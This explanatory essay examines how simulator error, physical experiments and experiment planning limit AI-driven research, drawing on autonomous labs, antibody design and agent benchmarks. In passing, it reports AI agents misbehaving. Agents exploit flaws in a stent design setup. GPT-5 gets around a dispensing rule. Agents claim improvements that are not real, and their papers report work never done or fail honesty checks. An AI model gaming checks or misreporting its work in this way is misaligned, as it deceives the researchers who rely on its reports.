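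To keep the search fast, the program calculates stress on a coarse mesh, and a finer mesh gives values that differ by up to about a factor of two. It also simplifies the supports and materials. Either a language model or a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to the best designs so far, can choose what to try next. The researchers' new coils came from the genetic algorithm, so they show what automation can do but not whether a language model would do it better. However, language models wrote most of the program's code.

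Their results also show that a manufacturer would have to place the coils precisely. In a simulated machine with a radius of one metre, displacing the coils by 1.4 millimetres doubled the field error on average. A designer can look for coils that tolerate larger displacements, but somebody has to measure how accurately a factory can make the coils.

An agent at Lawrence Livermore runs tens of thousands of simulations from one instruction to design the fuel capsule of a laser-fusion machine. Its users can make a promising capsule and fire lasers at it, which gives them an advantage over stellarator designers, who have to build a new set of coils to test a new shape.

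These projects cover the shape of the plasma, the magnets and the fuel pellet, which belongs to a different kind of plant from the other two. They don't cover the blanket that breeds tritium, the exhaust or the maintenance robots. None of the projects requires making all the parts of a plant work together, which is when many interactions between them would appear.

### How model error misleads an optimiser

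An optimiser picks the design with the best predicted result, which may rank first because it is good or because the simulator overestimates it. Suppose an agent compares equally good designs using a simulator whose predictions are typically off by 5% in either direction. The top-ranked of ten designs will look about 8% better than it is, and the top-ranked of a thousand about 16% better. If the designs' true performance also typically varies by 5%, the top-ranked of a thousand will look 23% better than average but actually be about 11% better. Simulating more designs then still finds better ones, but the simulator also overestimates the winner by more.

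This happened on a small scale with the stent. The researchers took four designs, each the best of its series, made the struts a thousandth of a millimetre thinner and simulated them again. The change was far too small to matter in practice, yet all four scored slightly worse. Each had probably come out best partly because the program happened to divide it into blocks in a way that raised its score.

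Errors that are always in the same direction are more dangerous, because an optimiser can exploit them. Starostina and colleagues also ran Tosca on its own standard example, a metal plate with a hole, to reduce the highest stress at the edge of the hole. Tosca produced an edge with a step too sharp for its coarse mesh to represent properly. The coarse mesh predicted a highest stress of 95.5 megapascals, but a finer mesh gave 109.4. The same coarse mesh made the language models' smoother designs look 4 to 10% better than they were.

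On the stent, Tosca reduced its target, the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, by 39%, but strain built up in neighbouring patches that it couldn't move. One spot reached a strain of 0.47, although the material had been tested only up to 0.18. Above 0.18 the simulator assumes that stress stays constant, so its stress results could no longer show the optimiser that the design was getting worse.

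Language models also exploit mistakes in how a design problem is set up. When GPT-6 Astra wasn't told that it was designing a stent, it moved a strut away from one of the points that hold the stent still in the simulation. This change was useless because those points add strain that a real stent wouldn't have. Even when it was told what the part was, it twice proposed a longer stent, which shortens by a smaller percentage but by the same amount. The researchers had to rewrite the limit on shortening in millimetres.

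A simulator's prices can also be wrong. Real suppliers charge more for efficient equipment, but in Buonanno and colleagues' simulator it costs no more than inefficient equipment, so the cheapest design has every efficiency at its maximum. The researchers expected this result and point it out.

A finer mesh removes errors like the one at the edge of the hole. A second simulator catches mistakes that only the first one makes. Designers can also restrict the optimiser to the range covered by the material tests. A capable agent could take all these precautions without being told to, which is one way better models should make simulated designs more reliable.

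However, none of them supplies physics that both simulators lack. Even Livermore's codes wrongly predicted ignition. The most detailed simulations of a tokamak's plasma are also far too slow to check hundreds of candidate designs. An optimiser looking for a working fusion plant has to explore conditions in which nobody has tested its simulator.

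## AI systems that learn from physical experiments

Real experiments include physics that simulators leave out, so some researchers now connect AI models to laboratories. In an autonomous laboratory, a model chooses what to test, robots run the tests, and instruments measure the results, which the model uses to choose the next tests. People usually write the robots' procedures, stock supplies and repair whatever breaks.

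### Six rounds of protein chemistry

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used such a laboratory to make protein more cheaply. Their method, cell-free protein synthesis, replaces living bacteria with lysate, the working contents of bacteria that have been broken open. They mix the lysate with DNA that encodes the protein and with many salts, sugars, amino acids and other ingredients. The best amount of one ingredient often depends on the amounts of the others.

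Smith, Wong and colleagues describe each step in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed the contents of each plate, a plastic tray with 384 tiny wells. A plate held up to 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each, plus controls. A checking program rejected designs the laboratory couldn't make, so the researchers asked for twice as many as they needed. Other software translated the accepted designs into instructions for the robots. Robotic arms and a track carried each plate between machines that added the ingredients and kept it warm, usually for 20 hours. The test protein glows green, so an instrument measured the brightness of each well to determine how much protein it contained. GPT-5 received the measurements, wrote notes on them and designed the next round.

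The project ran for six rounds and 480 plates over six months. GPT-5 designed the first 146 plates without seeing any results, and they were useful partly for improving the measurements. GPT-5 pointed out in its notes that copies of the same mixture could vary by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff changed some of the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%.

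The lowest cost per gram of protein fell in every round. The best mixture cost $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 published for the previous best. Performance jumped in the fourth round, just after the researchers had given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous best mixture. They had also switched to a different DNA design and improved the lysate, so nobody can tell from these results how much of the jump came from learning from earlier rounds.

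GPT-5 wasn't responsible for all of the 40% saving either. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the previous best mixture. Ginkgo's standard procedure used a sixth less lysate and about two-fifths less DNA in every well, so GPT-5 didn't choose those reductions. It still had to find mixtures that worked with less of both, and the cheapest one produced 27% more protein per litre than the published mixture.

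Even a real experiment can mislead an optimiser if its conditions differ from the conditions of use. The cheapest mixture made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in a small tube but only 0.29 in the wells of a plate, probably because less oxygen reached it there. Of the six best mixtures that Smith and colleagues list, the one that made the most protein in wells came second to last in tubes. Some of this may be chance, because the measurements in wells were noisy. But the wells were also an imperfect substitute for the tubes, much as a simulator is for a machine, so the researchers retested promising mixtures in tubes by hand.

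The tests also covered only one protein. When the researchers tried one of the new mixtures on twelve others, a standard test clearly showed six of them and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that it still has to show that the result carries over to other proteins and other versions of the method.

### When one round does better than five

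AI can sometimes improve a laboratory method with fewer than thousands of tests. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with the start-up Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 improved a standard way of copying DNA. In this method, biologists join two pieces of DNA, then get bacteria to take up the joined DNA and copy it. Scientists did the laboratory work by hand, and each test cycle took one or two days.

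For the joining step, GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 procedures per round and received the best results before proposing more. After five rounds and 44 reactions, the best procedure was 2.6 times as efficient as the original. For the second step, GPT-5 proposed 13 procedures in a single round, and the best was 36 times as efficient as the original. That procedure spins the bacteria to the bottom of the tube and removes half the liquid before the DNA is added. Biologists generally avoid this because they consider the cells fragile. Together, the two changes made the process 79 times as efficient.

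OpenAI calls the single round "one-shot", but someone still had to test all 13 procedures to find out which worked. The second step may have had more room for improvement, so the comparison does not show that feedback is useless.

The winning joining procedure shows how prior knowledge can help a search. It adds two proteins, RecA and gp32, that help matching loose ends of DNA pair up. Either protein alone made the process worse than the original, so a search that changed one ingredient at a time would have rejected both. GPT-5 proposed adding both at once. Biochemists had already studied the two proteins in combination, but apparently nobody had used the pair as a practical method.

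Many of the other procedures that did best in the first screening did less well when the scientists retested them. The scientists had measured each procedure only once in that screening, so some ranked near the top by luck, just as an optimiser tends to select designs whose performance its simulator overestimates. Repeating the measurements corrects this kind of error but requires more tests.

The strongest result of this kind from 2026 is in chemistry. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 working with an automated laboratory run by the company Molecule.one. The model generated and ranked thousands of research proposals, and chemists picked four of the highest-ranked for testing. One was to add a mild oxidant, such as TEMPO, to a reaction that usually gives poor yields. The reaction joins sulfonamides, a group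 of molecules common in medicines, to other building blocks.

Two rounds with 10,080 reactions raised the average yield from 16.6% to 25.2%. The share of reactions yielding more than 30%, which makes them more useful in practice, rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. After the first round, the system proposed follow-up tests, which showed that a much cheaper relative of TEMPO worked almost as well. Chemists then repeated 14 of the reactions by hand at a larger scale, and 11 improved.

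The experiments also supported two of the other three proposals and disproved one. Three supported proposals out of four is a high success rate for research, though it reflects the chemists' choices as well as the model's. The chemists also prepared supplies and corrected details of the plans, including a solvent that might have reacted with some of the oxidants.

All three projects had a number to improve and a test that measured it within days. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) describes ProtoPilot, an agent that writes laboratory procedures and revises them using the results. According to the paper, even routine work needs this feedback because reactions run inefficiently, samples get lost and machines fail, so laboratory automation "rarely succeeds as a one-shot generation problem".

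### The A-Lab's new materials

A laboratory can run its experiments well and still draw the wrong conclusion. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend checking separately whether the laboratory ran the intended experiment, whether the result changed what it did next, and whether the records support the claim. The best-known dispute about autonomous laboratories was about whether the records supported the claim.

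The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues gave it a list of compounds that calculations predicted would be stable. For each one, a model trained on published recipes suggested up to five ways to make it. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, then ground up the product and X-rayed it. Other models compared the X-ray pattern with the one expected from the predicted crystal. If the target compound made up less than half of the product, the lab's software identified which reactions had taken place and chose ingredients that avoided the unhelpful ones.

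In 17 days the A-Lab tried 353 recipes, and 30% of them worked. The corrected paper counts 36 successes among 57 targets. Recipes based on published work produced 30 of the 36, and recipes revised using feedback produced the other six. As the A-Lab learned which pairs of ingredients react, it could predict that some recipes would fail in the same way, which reduced the number left to try by up to 80%. But it couldn't grind a sample and heat it again. When people did that by hand, they made two more of the targets.

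The original paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton, with colleagues, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none were new. Much of the argument was about disorder, in which two kinds of atom share the same places in a crystal at random. Real materials may be disordered, but the calculations assign every atom a definite place. Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that two-thirds of the predicted compounds were ordered versions of materials that chemists already knew in disordered form. He also described the automated X-ray analysis as that of a complete novice. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied that a person could certainly analyse the samples better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

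In January 2026, *Nature* published a correction to the paper, *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that by "new" they had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction software, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. After analysing the remaining 40 successes by hand, they confirmed 36 and found the other four inconclusive. They still count a partly disordered version of a target as a success. The critics were therefore largely right about novelty, but the correction upheld most of the A-Lab's reported syntheses.

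The A-Lab's feedback couldn't have revealed that someone had already made the material, because its software checked whether the product resembled the target. Trying more recipes or using a faster robot wouldn't have helped. A good control experiment can catch some mistakes like this. Zhang Mengran (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, an article for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that Google researchers recently had an AI system design molecules and test them with a liquid-handling robot. At one point the system concluded that it had found better molecules, but a control showed that they didn't really recognise their target. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round.

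One experiment suggests that the predictions themselves often fail. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) took 34 compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly stable and tried to make each by melting the ingredients together in an electric arc. Only three attempts produced a previously unreported compound with a predicted, ordered structure, which is a stricter standard for success than the A-Lab's. Ten produced disordered versions of the predicted structure. Some of the others might still form by a different method.

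Predictions can be far better for materials that chemists understand well. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project in which researchers tried to make 16 compounds, all from one family, that they had predicted to be stable. They made 15, all previously unreported. Another group, working on sulfides and selenides, made none of its 15 target compounds. Whether a prediction could replace trial and error depended heavily on which compounds researchers were trying to make.

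### What breaks, and who repairs it

*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026), an article in *Scientific American*, describes the A-Lab at night. The lab works through experiments at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher, but everything stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. The robots can't always restart themselves, so a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message, and can log in from bed, look through the lab's cameras and try to fix the problem. In the early days, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button.

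These are ordinary problems that better robots should gradually solve. A robot built for the Red Queen Bio project could already carry out a whole copying experiment. It produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did, but it measured nearly the same improvement (2.1-fold, compared with 2.4-fold for people), which is the result the model needs.

In the Ginkgo project, the AI's mistakes caused serious design flaws in only two of the 480 plates. On one, GPT-5 got around the rule on the amount of a required solution and overfilled the wells. On the other, an error in converting units left every well with nothing but glucose and ribose, which can't make protein. The checking program missed both, and the researchers tightened it after the overfilled plate.

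### From milliseconds to years

The time an experiment takes depends mostly on what people want to know. PACMAN, a Princeton system that uses machine learning to control the plasma in a tokamak, works in milliseconds. It can make many corrections within a single shot because the plasma responds almost at once. It can do this only on a machine that already exists and has sensors and controls that act quickly enough.

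Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with the help of AI, is at the other extreme. Insilico dosed the first patient in its Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval, in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. A better model can suggest another drug in an afternoon, but doctors still have to watch patients long enough to see whether the drug slows the damage to their lungs.

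| What is being tested | Length of one test | Pace of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma control with PACMAN | Milliseconds | Continuous corrections during a shot |
| Inorganic powders in the A-Lab | 4 hours of heating, plus preparation and X-rays | 353 recipes in 17 days |
| Copying DNA, with Red Queen Bio | 1 to 2 days | 5 rounds for the joining step |
| Protein mixtures, with Ginkgo | Usually 20 hours of incubation | 6 rounds in 6 months |
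| Rentosertib in patients | Years | Approval possible around 2029 or 2030 |

An experimental cycle can take much longer than the test itself. The Ginkgo reactions took less than a day, but the last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each. Even instant reactions would probably have saved little of that time. More machines and quicker preparation might have saved much more, and an AI could help with both. In the drug trial, most of the wait is the test itself. Enrolling more patients at once makes the result more certain, but it doesn't speed up the changes in their lungs.

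### Antibodies that worked in the first round

The best evidence that AI can reduce the number of physical experiments needed comes from antibodies, proteins that bind to a particular target. Many modern drugs are antibodies. To find one, researchers traditionally immunise an animal or screen millions or billions of candidates for ones that bind to the target.

*Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) describes Chai-2, a model from the company Chai Discovery. Chai-2 designed antibodies for 52 targets, none of which had a known antibody in the Protein Data Bank, the collection of protein structures that AlphaFold learned from. The researchers made and tested at most 20 designs for each target, in a single round. About 16% of the designs bound their targets, compared with less than 0.1% for earlier computational methods, and half the targets had at least one design that bound.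 Going from design to laboratory result took under two weeks.

At a hit rate of 0.1%, a researcher has to test about 700 designs to have an even chance of finding one that binds, compared with four at a hit rate of 16%. The improvement came from a better model rather than faster tests.

Success rates varied widely between targets, however. If every design had had the average 16% chance of binding, 20 designs per target would have produced at least one success for about 97% of the targets, not 50%. For the harder targets, another 20 designs from the same model might not have helped much. The researchers also couldn't tell in advance which designs would bind, so they had to test up to 1,040 of them. If they had delivered one untested antibody per target, about five in six would have failed.

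Plentiful data and a narrow, well-defined goal made this possible. The Protein Data Bank holds more than 200,000 structures from decades of laboratory work, and biologists have read the sequences of hundreds of millions of natural proteins. A new antibody is made of the same twenty amino acids as the known ones and binds to its target through the same forces at about the same temperature, so the model can combine patterns that people have already measured many times. A laboratory can test within days whether an antibody binds, but finding out whether it is safe and cures anyone takes the same kind of trial as rentosertib.

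A fusion plant as a whole has neither advantage. Its designers have data from at most a few thousand well-validated plasma shots, mostly under similar conditions, and the plant has to run outside those conditions. Its goal is clear enough, but a quick test of one part can't show that the whole plant will export power.

Learning from experiments is more promising for some of a fusion reactor's materials. An autonomous laboratory could make hundreds of variants of a steel, or of the lithium ceramics that some designs use to breed tritium, and measure their strength or how well they conduct heat. With enough results, a model might learn to suggest good materials at the first attempt, as Chai-2 does with antibodies. But designers also need to know how each material behaves after years of bombardment by fusion neutrons, and a model would have hardly any measurements of that to learn from.

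## Planning experiments and changing course

The Ginkgo laboratory could test dozens of mixtures on every plate, so one badly chosen mixture mattered little. A team that has to irradiate steel for two and a half years, or wait for time on a tokamak, can't waste many tests. It needs to work out beforehand which test is most likely to change its next decision. It can also save money by running tests in an order that rules out bad designs cheaply, and by recognising when more testing is pointless.

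### What a test is worth

The value of a test is the expected value of the best choice once the result is known, minus the expected value of the best choice now, minus the cost of the test. Expected value is the average value of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

Suppose a plant costs 10 to build and returns 20 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The designers think it has a 0.4 chance of working. Building it now would lose 2 on average (0.4 × 20 − 10), so their best choice is not to build it, which is worth 0.

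Now suppose they can make a prototype, at a cost of 1, that shows with certainty whether the plant will work. In 40% of cases it will, and they build the plant and gain 10. Otherwise they give up. The average gain is 4, or 3 after paying for the prototype, so the test raises the project's value from 0 to 3.

Real prototypes can give wrong results. If 90% of good designs and 20% of bad ones pass the prototype test, 48% of all designs pass, and three-quarters of those are good. Building after a pass gains 5 on average (0.75 × 20 − 10), so the project is worth 0.48 × 5 − 1 = 1.4. If 60% of bad designs passed, a design that passed would have only an even chance of working. Building it would just break even on average, and the designers would lose the 1 they spent on the test.

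The designers can use the same calculation to decide when to stop testing. After one pass on the 90%/20% prototype, a second prototype is only just worth its cost if its errors are independent of the first one's. A failure would cut the plant's chance of working from 75% to 27%, and the designers would abandon it. After two passes the chance is 93%. A failure on a third prototype would only lower it to 63%, which is still high enough to justify building the plant. Since the designers would build the plant whatever the result, they shouldn't make a third prototype.

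A failed prototype often shows the designers how to improve the plant. The calculation leaves out this benefit, so a prototype can be worth more than its calculated value.

When a design has to pass several tests, their order matters too. Suppose one test takes 1 hour and rejects 5% of designs, and another takes 3 hours and rejects 60%. Starting with the shorter test takes 3.85 hours per design on average, while starting with the longer one takes 3.40, because most designs never reach the second test. If the tests reject designs independently, the team should start with the test that has the lowest ratio of time to chance of rejection. A one-hour simulation that eliminates half the candidates will nearly always come before a prototype.

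The arithmetic is easy given the probabilities, but researchers have to estimate those themselves. Doing so is a large part of research taste, the judgment about which ideas and experiments are worth the resources they use. Greenblatt found that his agents lacked this taste.

### Fewer tests or fewer rounds

A planner also has to decide how many tests to run in each round. A round is a batch of tests that a team runs at the same time before reading all the results and choosing the next batch.

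Suppose an engineer wants to know at what load a part breaks, and has divided the possible loads into 1,024 intervals. Each test puts one load on a fresh copy of the part, which either holds or breaks. The engineer can find the right interval in one round by testing every boundary between intervals at once, but this takes 1,023 copies. Two rounds take 62 copies, 31 to narrow the answer to a block of 32 intervals and 31 to find the interval within that block. Testing one copy per round and halving the range each time takes only ten copies, but ten rounds.

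| Rounds | Copies per round | Total copies | Total time at six months a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 6 months |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 1 year |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 5 years |

The second round saves 961 copies. Going from five rounds to ten saves five more copies and takes another two and a half years, which would make sense only if each copy were extremely expensive.

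Real copies vary in strength, so an engineer would need to repeat some tests. The tests in this example are also unusually easy to plan, because the engineer knows every test that could matter before starting. In research, the first results often show that the team was asking the wrong question.

### Choosing experiments when the simulator is wrong

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), from Lawrence Livermore, tests how well agents plan experiments when their simulator may be wrong. An agent gets a plate of unknown material that a heater warms from the front while air cools the back. It has the results of one heating experiment and can design four more, choosing the heater's power, how long to run it and where to put the thermometers. It then reports how well the material conducts heat, how much heat the material stores and how quickly the plate loses heat to the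 air. For each answer, it gives a range it is 95% sure contains the true value.

The agent can fit a simulator to its measurements, but in some tasks the simulator leaves out a feature of the plate, such as a glued joint, heat loss through the sides, or a material that conducts heat better as it warms up. The "real" plate is itself a more detailed simulation, so the researchers know the right answers exactly.

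When the simulator had the right physics, the newer models nearly always gave ranges that contained the true value, even when they first had to correct a simulation that was too coarse. The table shows how three of them did when the simulator was missing some of the physics.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges that contained the true value | 99% | 94% | 62% |
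| Runs that named the missing physics | 89% | 66% | 35% |
| Runs with a low-power experiment | 50% | 70% | 8% |
| Runs that based the answer on a single experiment | 94% | 96% | 39% |

The two best models looked for conditions in which the faulty simulator was nearly right. In one task, the material conducted heat better when hot, and the agent had to report its conductivity at room temperature, which was 0.70. Opus heated the plate hard every time and reported 1.2, with a range from 0.80 to 1.75. Astra also ran gentle experiments that barely warmed the plate, and reported 0.70. Opus could have estimated this value closely from its own data, because a straight line through its two results, extended back to zero heating, gives 0.71.

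Opus, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 did no better when the researchers advised them to widen their ranges. When the researchers described Astra's strategy to them, their estimates came closer to the truth, but they also narrowed their ranges, so the ranges contained the true value only slightly more often. The description helped most where the strategy was a single action, heating gently. It didn't help with the glued joint, where an agent has to interpret temperatures at different depths.

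More reasoning helped Opus a great deal. At its second-highest reasoning setting, it wrote about 13 times as much, and its ranges contained the true value 97% of the time. It seems to have improved mainly by choosing better among the data it had, since even at the highest setting it ran a low-power experiment in only 18% of runs. Older and open-weight models did not detectably improve with more reasoning.

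All the newer Claude models and Astra also predicted the result of an experiment more powerful than any they could run, and the true result was within their stated range every time. An engineer who saw those predictions succeed might well have trusted the models' wrong values for the material.

Fusion designers can use the same strategy for some properties of materials, but not for the plasma in a power plant, because an experiment under milder conditions can't show how the plasma behaves at full power.

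### The shadow evaluations

The agents in the heating tasks knew what they had to measure, but in open-ended research an agent also has to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with what they call a shadow evaluation. An agent researches the main question of an unpublished AI paper and writes its own paper, which the original authors grade as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

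They did this for two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about whether people could break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by adjusting the model's internal numbers. The other was about how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, further credits for experiments, and internet access.

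The authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on the alarm 1 out of 6. But they were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. The agents also did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and themselves fixing most problems with the computers. In a survey before the experiments, nearly all of the authors' collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

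The agents made poor decisions about what to do with their results. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods to compare. It got some basic positive results from the first method, ignored the other two and ended its exploration after five hours. The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, largely because of small experiments with artificial data. It then argued in a paper that no such alarm was possible. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

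A negative result from a weak experiment is a poor reason to abandon an idea. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being right, and a small experiment would give a positive result for 40% of right ideas and 10% of wrong ones. A negative result would only lower the idea's chance of being right to 22%. If the idea was worth investigating before the experiment, it probably still is, and the next step should be a stronger test.

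The agents could have paid for stronger tests. The personality agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 and the alarm agent about 40%, although both could check their budgets at any time and the researchers had encouraged them to use the money. Seven hours before the original deadline, one agent announced that it had finished, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. The researchers then gave both agents an extra day, which is included in the six days.

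Backtracking means abandoning an approach and returning to an earlier point to try another. The agents did this with individual experiments but never with the whole project. Their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same problems as the human graders. The agents responded to its reviews by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They often gave other work to helper agents that had no information about the failed approach, but they rarely used such helpers to start again.

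The problem persisted when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different scaffolding, OpenAI's Codex. This agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money went on trying out ideas, which left little to run a large test of the best one or write the paper. It did find and use a dataset that had changed in the real world, which the first agent had mostly failed to do.

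Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. It covers two questions and five runs, including two pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed the alarm agent towards its negative result. A software bug reset the alarm agent's session 14 times and the personality agent's five times. Two-thirds of the collaborators surveyed thought that poor scaffolding might explain a failed run.

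The researchers also began the study with a view on self-improving AI. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a shorter account of the study, two of them acknowledge that they are known for thinking runaway self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon. They looked for collaborators who disagreed, and would like future studies to include opponents of their view in the core team.

Spending logs and timelines don't depend much on opinion, so the evidence that these agents planned badly is fairly strong. The researchers' belief that more time wouldn't have helped is less clearly right, because the original authors had months and used far more computing power. When the personality agent got its extra day, it did try a new method in a nine-hour experiment, which failed.

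### How widely agents search

Agents may also keep returning to the same few designs. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave six agents six machine-learning tasks, such as identifying birds in photographs and forecasting the weather. They ran each agent on each task with and without a collection of papers and code written by humans, making 72 combinations. The agent had 24 hours and up to ten attempts for each combination.

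To compare designs, the researchers divided the human methods for each task into modules, such as data preparation, and listed the choices people made for each. They then counted how many modules differed between an agent's method and the nearest human method. About 45% of the agents' methods matched a human one in every module, and another 28% differed in only one. An agent typically tried only three or four different designs in up to ten attempts.

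Ten of the 72 combinations equalled or beat the best human result, but eight of those were on one task, identifying emotions in text. The agents opened only 5.4% of the papers and code they received. Giving them this material made little difference, since results improved in 20 of the 36 comparisons and got worse in 15.

Staying close to human designs may have been sensible. On five of the six tasks, the best method any agent found differed from a human one in at most one module, and none of the 23 methods that didn't fit the human modules at all ranked in the top quarter for its task. An agent that has only ten attempts and knows what has worked for people has good reason to start there. Some of the repeated attempts were probably useful too, because an attempt that only changes a method's settings counts as a repeat. But three or four designs in ten attempts still looks like too little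 exploration on the tasks where every agent fell well short of the best human result.

Other evidence suggests that successful agents keep trying new ideas for longer. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji et al., 2026) analysed the logs of 119 runs on tasks that included chip design and training language models. On nine of ten tasks, the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did, though this doesn't prove that the new ideas caused the success. The paper also found that only 16 to 29% of agents' claimed improvements were real, and an agent that counts false improvements as progress has less reason to change course.

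Better scaffolding could make up for some of this. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), agents working on code for graphics chips repeatedly declared their solutions optimal and waited, even when prompted to continue. Dividing the same budget among several shorter sessions could work better than one long one. But agents can also restart too often. In *Frontier-Eng*, many short series of tests did worse than one long series.

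Agents can also record what each conclusion depends on. *DeepRewind* (2026) describes software that does this for web research agents. When new evidence contradicts a claim, the software removes the conclusions that depended on it and keeps the rest. Agents using it drew 59% fewer conclusions before they had enough evidence, but they reported only 3.6 percentage points more of the important findings. Avoiding early mistakes evidently isn't enough unless the agent then finds something better.

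### Whether newer models plan better

Newer models do better on the heating tasks. In cases with missing physics, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranges contained the true value 39% of the time, compared with 99% for Fable 5.2. Fable does more reasoning by default, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. When Weston and colleagues set it to low effort, so that it wrote slightly less than Opus 5.5 normally does, its ranges still contained the true value 80% of the time, compared with 62% for Opus.

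Agents have also made progress on harder problems. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 15 follow-up studies to published or forthcoming papers, including some on plasma physics. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed the studies, which could all be done on a computer, and listed what a good follow-up would have to achieve. Agents met 60% of these requirements with Claude Opus 4.8, 67% with Opus 5 and 80% with Opus 5.5. They met 75% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 84% with GPT-6 Astra.

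Even so, none of the 135 papers from nine agents met every requirement. The standard is severe, and 128 papers lacked a required file or record. But 83 also missed scientific targets, and 114 failed an honesty check, often because the paper didn't match the code or reported work the agent hadn't done. The newest models again did much better. Eleven of Astra's 15 papers passed the honesty check, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Astra was also the judge, which may have raised its scores.

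The researchers read the logs of 64 runs and found poor backtracking in 34 of them. The agents noticed they were missing a requirement but wrote about the shortfall instead of trying to fix it. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that its new method did worse than the old one on all three materials it was supposed to transfer to, then wrote the paper anyway. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers restarted them up to five times. Runs that lasted longer didn't produce better papers.

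The newest models also have much room to improve on the most realistic test of experimental planning, *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026). It has 52 tasks built from the records of real laboratories. The agent being tested receives the notes and data that a laboratory had at some point in its work, and requests experiments in ordinary language. A second agent looks up the results in the laboratory's records or calculates them with programs fitted to its data. Each experiment uses up part of a budget.

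Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 45 out of 100. Replaying the route that the records showed to be right scored 97.8, but that route benefits from hindsight, so that score isn't a fair measure of how a human scientist would do. One serious mistake in a report reduced its score to zero. Claude Opus 5.5, which averaged 40, passed none of the tasks when it couldn't run experiments, so it couldn't have been relying on memory.

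Of 16 runs in which Opus scored zero, 12 failed because of a bad decision about experiments. The most common mistake was accepting an explanation without running a test that could have ruled it out. In one task, measurements of the sugar in oysters came out about 30% too low. Opus checked the pipettes with water and decided they were fine, but this check couldn't show whether the step that transferred one microlitre of sample was at fault. Opus never tested that step, where the pipette was delivering only about 70% of the right amount.

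A larger budget would rarely have made these runs succeed. Opus had used at least 90% of its budget in only eight of 21 failures, and doubling the budget led to two more passes.

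## How test cycles limit the speed of automated research

An AI can shorten a research programme by thinking faster, but it can usually save more time by choosing designs and tests well enough to need fewer test cycles. If a programme runs n cycles in sequence, its total length is n × (thinking time + building time + testing time).

Suppose a team needs eight cycles to make a new machine work. Each cycle takes 6 months of design and 18 months of building and testing, so the programme lasts 16 years. An AI that designs 100 times as fast finishes each design in under two days. But each of the eight rounds of building and testing still takes 18 months, so the programme lasts 12 years. Speeding up design by another factor of ten would save only 13 more days.

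If the AI's designs are also good enough for the machine to work after three cycles, the programme takes 4.5 years. If building and testing are three times as fast too, it takes 1.5 years.

| | Design takes 6 months | Design is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Eight cycles, 18 months of building and testing in each | 16 years | 12 years |
| Eight cycles, 6 months of building and testing in each | 8 years | 4 years |
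| Three cycles, 18 months of building and testing in each | 6 years | 4.5 years |
| Three cycles, 6 months of building and testing in each | 3 years | 1.5 years |

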